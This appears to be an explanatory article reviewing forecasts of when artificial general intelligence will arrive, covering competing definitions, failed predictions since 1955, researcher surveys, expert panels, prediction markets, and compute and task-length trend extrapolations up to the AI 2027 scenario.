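# When AI Will Match Humans at Most Cognitive Tasks: The Forecasts and Who Makes Them

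## What counts as human-level AI, and how early predictions fared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks, rather than only one, such as chess or translation. Since the 1950s, people who study or build AI have been trying to predict when it will arrive. They call these forecasts timelines. Current timelines run from 2027 to the second half of the century, and some researchers think the question is too vague to answer.

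*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest assessment initiated by governments, describes four possible states of AI in 2030 instead of predicting a date for human-level AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues developed the scenarios with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and consider all four plausible. If progress stalls after 2025, AI systems in 2030 still need detailed prompting and review from people. If it slows, they are useful assistants. If recent rates hold, they can finish many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. If progress speeds up, they match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks and learn new skills on the job, though they mostly still lag in physical work. Only this last scenario amounts to AGI. The stall already looks doubtful, given what AI did in mathematics during 2026.

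*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of forecasts for the research institute RAND, done early in the year. Some company leaders expected AGI within one to four years, while prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had a midpoint of 2047.

By the time government officials have good evidence, it may be too late to act on it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls this an evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues advise planning for several scenarios, and the US government has acted on what models can do now. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI to limit an early preview of its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners while the model's capabilities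 were being assessed.

### Four definitions

Part of the disagreement over dates is a disagreement over what to date. Four definitions account for most of the forecasts in circulation.

| Definition | What has to exist | Who uses it | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most such work | OpenAI, in its founding charter | Not ruled out |
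| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers | Included |
| Full automation of labour | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | The same surveys | Included |
| A fixed list of tests | One system that passes every test on the list | Metaculus, a forecasting website | Included in the stricter of two lists |

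OpenAI's wording is the loosest. Sarma and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means. Measuring "most" by hours worked, wages paid or number of distinct tasks could give three different arrival dates for the same machines.

HLMI is far stricter, since it isn't met if people still do even one task better. The label is also used inconsistently. In an earlier survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used nearly the same name for machines that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which is a much lower bar. Sarma and colleagues use the stricter definition in one chapter and the looser one in another (language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked and revised). Interpreting an HLMI date therefore requires knowing which question the respondents answered.

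Full automation of labour should arrive no later than HLMI, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 put it at 2116, 69 years after HLMI. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by saying that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's instructions, which told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A more likely explanation is that the word "occupation" brings to mind surgeons and plumbers in a way that "task" does not. If so, neither date should be treated as very precise.

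Metaculus avoids vagueness by listing tests that a judge can check. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes its two lists. The weaker list includes taking the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, read from an image, and exploring every room in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stricter list requires a system to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with people who are trying to expose it as a machine, show expertise across many fields, and assemble a car (a scale model, in Metaculus's own wording) from instructions. Both lists require one unified system to do everything. Such specific tests also narrow the target, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates on such platforms earlier than the survey dates.

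Other definitions grade AI systems instead of setting a threshold. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) split human cognition into ten domains, borrowed from psychometrics, and score AI systems on each. On their scale, where 100% matches a well-educated adult, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest domains. Such a scale shows where a system falls short, but a forecaster who wants a date still has to choose which score counts as human-level.

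### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasters who share a definition of human-level AI may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when social transformation begins, with measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast transformation, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right.

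In medicine, for example, AI systems that diagnose as well as doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and staff training, according to Bengio and colleagues. A forecaster of capability would count the milestone as reached when the research result appeared. A forecaster of deployment would wait until hospitals used the system, and an economist might wait longer still, until the cost of care changed.

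The length of the gaps is disputed. US factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and coding assistants became common among programmers within one to four years of release. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help organise its own deployment, which no earlier technology could do. Electrification is therefore better evidence that a gap can exist than of how long it will last.

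Different definitions do not fully explain the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, reach very different conclusions.

### The systems of late 2026 as a test

Until recently, these distinctions were academic because no machine came near meeting any of the definitions. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and near-simultaneous proofs that two major classes of algebraic problems differ in how hard they are to compute. Few people have ever done work of this kind. Human researchers still chose the problems, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of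 the results.

The same generation of models sometimes fails questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and across the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than it did on text.

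That result needs two qualifications. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong in testing, so the 86% success rate doesn't apply to easy questions in general. Arithmetic also explains some of the drop, because a model or person who is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. But the weakness in vision looks worse in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception in which leading models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%.

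Current systems have the strongest claim to AGI in the sense of most cognitive tasks, at least where the tasks consist of text, code or mathematics and somebody can catch the occasional slip. They arguably meet OpenAI's standard too, but that is harder to establish, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence of ability in accountancy or nursing, and because systems whose agenda is still set by people may not count as "highly autonomous". They do not meet the definition of HLMI, because it includes physical work, and the United Nations panel listed interaction with physical systems among the remaining limitations in July 2026. They fall short of full automation of labour for the same reason. Their failures at counting would not be enough to rule out HLMI, since the definition allows any machine and a specialised one might count well. The stricter Metaculus list contains exams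 that look well within reach and a robotics test that probably is not.

Some prominent people say that AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Both also run companies that profit from the belief that AGI is here. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, are real evidence for their claim. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when additional software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The education writer Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called Astra "proto-AGI" because it had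 not yet shown superiority at most economically valuable work. Huang and Brockman could be right about most cognitive tasks, but they are wrong by the definitions that the surveys use.

### How to read a forecast

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. The usual figure is the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks human-level AI is 50% likely to have arrived. The median is often later than the most likely year, because arrival could take decades longer than expected but cannot come before today. Suppose a forecaster gives 2029 a 12% chance, more than any other year, but the running total of their yearly chances passes 50% only in 2033. This forecaster's median is 2033, four years after their most likely year.

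The width of the range matters as much as its middle. A median of 2035 with a 10% chance by 2028 calls for different preparations from the same median with almost no chance before 2033. A group's median is the middle person's answer, and it can hide wide disagreement. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts saw at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and its proof came about a year after the survey.

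The conditions attached to a forecast are the easiest part to miss. AI Impacts asks its survey respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their answers don't account for the chance of war, economic collapse or anything else that might halt research. Sarma and colleagues likewise assume for most of their analysis that investment and the growth of computing power will continue, though they grant that a technical plateau, tight credit or regulation could bring on another "AI winter", a period of little progress or funding. Without such assumptions, a forecast should give a later date, or at least a wider range of dates.

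### Predictions from 1955 to 2010

Researchers have tended to underestimate the problem since the field was named. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called artificial intelligence. Their list of problems included getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought ten well-chosen people could make a significant advance on at least one of these in two months. They gave no date for human-level AI, but others soon did.

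Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped write one of the first theorem-proving programs, predicted with Allen Newell in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years late. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important, but by a demanding standard it took until the 2020s. Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though he later disputed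 the quotation. None of this happened on time, and funders on both sides of the Atlantic cut their support in the 1970s.

Two early forecasts could still prove right. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil named 2029 as the year when machines would pass for human in conversation.

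In a study that first appeared in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often said it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from those that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues call this pattern "moving horizon" bias and caution that it is based on a limited dataset.

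The record is good evidence against trusting a date because of who gives it. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, but they still misjudged how much work remained. The record is also evidence against treating one impressive feat as a sign that AI will soon match humans at other tasks. Chess seemed to require general intelligence until a machine without it won, and the theorems of 2026 may mislead in the same way.

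The record is much weaker evidence of how wrong today's forecasts are. Until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong; a forecast of 2080 cannot, even if it is fifty years too late. A list of failures compiled before then will therefore always make forecasters seem too optimistic. Recent forecasts also depart from the old pattern, in which AGI stayed about the same number of years away. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus estimate moved from about 2070 to about 2033, which cut the expected wait from roughly fifty years to seven. Simon had only a handful of small programs to extrapolate from, while forecasters now have years of measurements of computing power and performance. The failures of the 1960s cannot show whether those measurements capture the right thing.

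## What surveys, expert panels and prediction markets say

Pooling many people's forecasts protects against one person's overconfidence, but not against a mistake they all share. Pooled forecasts made in 2026 differ widely. In July, Metaculus users predicted AGI in 2030. In the spring, an expert panel using a different definition gave answers that imply a date of roughly 2057.

### Surveys of AI researchers

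AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest survey, 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues responded in December 2024. The results came out in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: Uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. Todd thinks AI solved one in September 2026, though the result had not been formally validated when he wrote. VentureBeat reported that a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mathematics has moved faster than most fields, so a miss of 28 years there doesn't mean that every date in the survey is 28 years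 late. But the mathematical milestone was much more concrete than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The HLMI date of 2047 in Sarma and colleagues' review comes from the previous survey, in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that the survey's 2,778 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 352 respondents in 2016 had put the 50% date at 2061, and the 738 respondents in 2022 had put it at 2060. Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, published that August, first calculated the 2022 date as 2059. The wait until the 50% date therefore fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The obvious explanation for the last drop is ChatGPT, which came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also widened its invitations in 2023, from authors at two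 publication venues to authors at six, so part of the drop may come from asking different people.

AI Impacts calculates these years from an average of all the responses, rather than taking the middle respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average crosses 50%. Suppose three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 60% and 0%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2040, although two of the three think HLMI will probably have arrived before then. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve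 judgement calls.

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares this with an expected rate of around 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people, and with 4% for a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025. AI Impacts paid respondents and kept the invitation vague, to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions. Some still declined because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. His complaint was more about risk than dates. The clearest bias that AI Impacts measured in the date forecasts made the published year too late, because researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected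 high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than the others did but responded at 84% of the usual rate.

The wording of the question matters far more than any of this. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to be asked about either HLMI or full automation of labour, so the 69-year gap between the 50% dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation (down from 2164 in the 2022 survey), is close to a clean experiment on phrasing. The 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, show the same effect. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the forecast wait from 2023 3.5 times as long at the 10% point and nearly four times as long at the 50% point.

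In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi recommends treating 2047 as the researchers' real view and 2116 as meaningless, except for comparison with other answers to the same wording. But the contradiction between the two dates shows only that at least one is wrong, not which one. Grace herself described the 2022 headline date as biased because it left out the automation question, which produced much later answers. The researchers' collective answer falls in the 2040s or the next century, depending on how the question is worded.

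Robin Hanson, an economist, gets a late date by asking experts about past progress instead of the future. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he reported that experienced researchers typically thought their own subfield had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, without speeding up. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. The constant pace is the weak assumption, because a field that has covered 5% of the distance and keeps doubling that figure needs fewer than five more doublings to reach human level. Todd admits to a similar mistake with benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% turned out to be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Hanson's sample was also small and informal, and he collected it before today's language models existed.

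### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute sends new questions every month to a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. For the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

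This bar is higher than "most cognitive tasks", since a single profession in which AI still fell short would delay it, but lower than HLMI, because it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than the person.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, if it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

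The 2050 figure is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI comes this century. Multiplying each of the experts' probabilities by 0.8 removes that assumption and gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The 50% point is about 2057, halfway between the last two dates. These estimates are rough because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers, and the person in the middle on one may be far from the middle on the other.

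A more basic objection is that panelists have to predict one another's opinions. Somebody who expects AGI in 2038, but thinks experts will argue for another five years about whether it has arrived, should answer 2043. Some people called GPT-6 Astra AGI and others did not, which suggests that such arguments could last a long time. The panel's membership will also change over the decades. Somebody has to decide whether AGI has arrived, and the institute's approach leaves that to a majority of experts, who are better judges than a company with a product to sell. But the panelists are forecasting when most experts will agree that AGI has arrived, which will probably be later than when it actually arrives.

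Even with that delay, the panel's date of 2050 is hard to reconcile with the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. A machine that qualified as HLMI would more than meet the panel's standard of performance and cost, and the panelists had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. Their date should therefore have been much earlier than the researchers' date, but it was three years later. Some of the mismatch arises because the two groups contain different people and because survey respondents were told to assume that science continues undisrupted. It would still be unwise to rely on either date to within a decade.

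The panel's expectations of AI's effects have risen. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, the institute asked how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, for superforecasters.

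### The general public

The same wave included members of the public, who moved much less, from 7.18 to 7.25. They also expect slower technical progress. One question asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, using a benchmark from the evaluator METR. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

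All three groups made similar forecasts for the near future. When the survey opened, the best model could handle tasks of an hour and a half at that success rate. The public expected three hours by the end of 2026, the experts 3.4 and the superforecasters 3.5. These forecasts make the public's date of 2037 for eight-hour tasks look strange. The public allowed about eight months for task length to double from an hour and a half to three hours, but a decade for it to grow from three hours to eight, which takes less than one and a half doublings. The experts also expected a slowdown, but a milder one. People may forecast this year from the trend and the 2030s from a general feeling for how slowly the world changes. If so, the same habit would distort their dates for AGI.

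### Prediction platforms

Anyone can join Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions and scores them when a question is settled. In late July 2026, Metaculus users expected a system to pass its weaker list of tests on 3 September 2027 and its stricter list on 8 November 2030. About 1,800 people had contributed. Only the stricter list includes the robotics test and the two-hour conversation, in which the judges may send images and audio as well as text. The system must be publicly announced, but it doesn't have to be for sale, and there is no limit on what it costs to run.

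| When users were forecasting | Date for the stricter list | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | About 50 |
| Mid-2023 | 2031 | About 8 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | About 5 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | Nearly 8 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | About 7 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | About 6½ |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | Just over 4 |

Nearly all of the fall happened before mid-2023, and the date has since moved both later and earlier. Early in 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was April 2030, with a 25% chance by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. By October the median was three years later, and a companion question by the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) gives the range then as October 2028 to June 2045. A copy that Longterm Wiki made in March 2026 shows September 2032,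 and by July the date was back in 2030. About 300 people had joined the question since early 2025, so part of this movement may reflect who was answering. Because the median can move by three years within a single year, one month's figure may not represent the crowd's considered view.

The forecast for the weaker list of tests is one of the few in this field that can already be partly checked. In July 2023, as The Decoder reported, the median forecast on Metaculus was that a system would pass in January 2026. Six months after that date, the median was September 2027. A missed median doesn't necessarily make a forecast bad, and the tests require a single system to do everything, including play an old video game that few companies have a commercial reason to master. Still, the median on this question was too early, while most other forecasts of AI progress in the same period were too late.

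Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a copy of the stricter question with the same rules. In April 2026 its expected year was 2036, about three and a half years later than the Metaculus date from March. Only 23 people had traded on the Manifold question. Its figure is an average over years up to 2100, and a few bets on the distant future pull an average later than a median. Real money would give traders a stronger reason to be careful, but real-money betting works poorly for distant events because a trader who is right about 2045 has to tie up money until then.

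The Metaculus and expert panel forecasts are about 27 years apart, once the panel's date is adjusted for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The panel's conditions on price and sale, and its requirement of majority agreement, could explain some of that gap but are unlikely to explain most of it, especially as the Metaculus criteria include a physical test and the panel's definition does not. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the forecasters. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who follow AI closely enough to forecast it for fun may expect more from it. In early 2025, they gave a 1.7% chance to AGI arriving after 2199, whereas the panel's median expert gives a 20% chance that there will be no agreement on AGI before 2100.

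### How accurate these groups have been

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but the same kinds of people have made shorter-term forecasts that can be checked. Todd compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. Todd, who had joined the expert panel in August 2025, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September.

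Todd chose which forecasts to examine after the results were in, and had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the selection may favour that view. Other evidence supports the broad finding, though. In the panel's eighth wave, experts expected METR's 80% measure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

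In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and debating questions about catastrophic risks, including those from AI (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no significant difference in accuracy between the tournament's groups, and both superforecasters and experts far outperformed educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, which is another reason for modesty. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. Extending the trend would have worked rather well for a fast-moving quantity like AI performance,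 while assuming no change would have done terribly.

One group of 421 people did accurately forecast how AI would perform at the end of 2025, according to a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They made their predictions in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
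| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were mostly people early in their careers who follow AI closely, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Two of their benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was somewhat high and two were low. They forecast a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd, months later, forecast for the end of 2026. Their forecasts on other topics were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

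Todd's scores and Epoch AI's don't test dates for AGI, so they don't show that people with early dates have earned more trust. Epoch AI's data count against that conclusion. Within its group, those who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be chance. A person can correctly expect test scores to rise sharply and still expect a long wait for AGI, if the tests miss most of what human workers do. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. One crucial difference between them is how much they think a benchmark score shows about how far away AGI is.

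## Forecasts built on computing power, task length and the speed of AI research

To make a trend-based forecast, forecasters take a quantity that has been growing steadily, assume how large it must become for AI to match humans, and calculate when it will reach that size. They have used training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), the length of the tasks that AI can finish and, in recent months, the speed of AI research itself. They can measure the growth reasonably well, but nobody knows what level corresponds to AGI, and much of the disagreement over dates comes from that uncertainty.

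### Computing power

The best-known early forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, so the method is called "biological anchors". The lowest anchor is based on the roughly 10²⁴ calculations a human brain performs while a person grows up and learns a trade, assuming perhaps 10¹⁵ calculations a second for thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over evolution. The anchors in between are estimates for training a neural network with about as much processing power as a brain.

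Cotra gave each anchor a weight. She then projected how much compute developers could afford as budgets grew, chips became cheaper and algorithms improved, and looked for the year when this would meet the requirement. She estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022 she moved that date to 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the main objection in 2021. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation too differently for one to show how much the other needs. The anchors give his view some support. The lowest and highest are 17 powers of ten apart, so the date depends heavily on the weight given to each. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twenty times the figure for a human upbringing, yet it still fell well short of an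 adult. But Cotra's dates now look too late, and her projection of algorithmic progress is a more likely cause than the comparison with brains. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, while Epoch AI's researchers later estimated that for language models it halves about every eight months.

Early in 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that software forecasts she had made that January were much too conservative. In November, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that extrapolating recent progress at Anthropic implies superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive, so it shouldn't be read as her median forecast.

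Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the same reasoning but assumed faster growth in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to keep growing about threefold a year, added the gains from turning chatbots into agents, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

A few months later, news reports that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company hoped led many people to say that scaling had hit a wall. They had a point about training ever larger models on ever more text. But companies put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and into letting models reason for longer before they answer, and progress then sped up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, the length of task that AI could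 complete had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and was now growing about tenfold a year. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute, but METR's figures showed no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on every task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. The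 horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the AI's speed, and an AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

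In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025.

A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long as 27 hours, which is 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, those doublings would take a little over 22 months, so AI would reach a one-year horizon in about October 2028. If each doubling took seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, the date would be mid-2030.

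The starting point matters less than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that size is 1.2 doublings and would shift the October 2028 date by about four months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, which would shift the date by less than two months.

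An AI with a one-year horizon could still fall well short of AGI. METR's tasks are largely software tasks with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares the AI with a new hire or freelancer, who lacks the background knowledge of someone already on the project. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Closing a tenfold gap takes 3.3 doublings, or a year at the current pace. Where AI is a thousand times behind, it would therefore reach the same horizon three years later, if it improved equally fast. An AI with a one-year horizon would also fail half of all year-long projects, a failure rate that would make a human worker hard to employ.

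AI may improve more slowly at work that is hard to score, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. METR's November tests included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

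Evidence from inside the companies also supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported weaker results. According to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours on OpenAI's own research, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

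Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data for a broader critique. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are approximate because he infers METR's horizons from models' scores on a general index of benchmarks. A constant gap of 33 times would delay the forecast by only 18 months, the time needed for five doublings. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. Four months are too few to establish a growth rate, but if the difference persists, the October 2028 forecast has little bearing on ordinary work.

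### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most influential forecast to use METR's data is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, then takes over research, and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for this rapid progress, but that his median estimate had already slipped to 2028.

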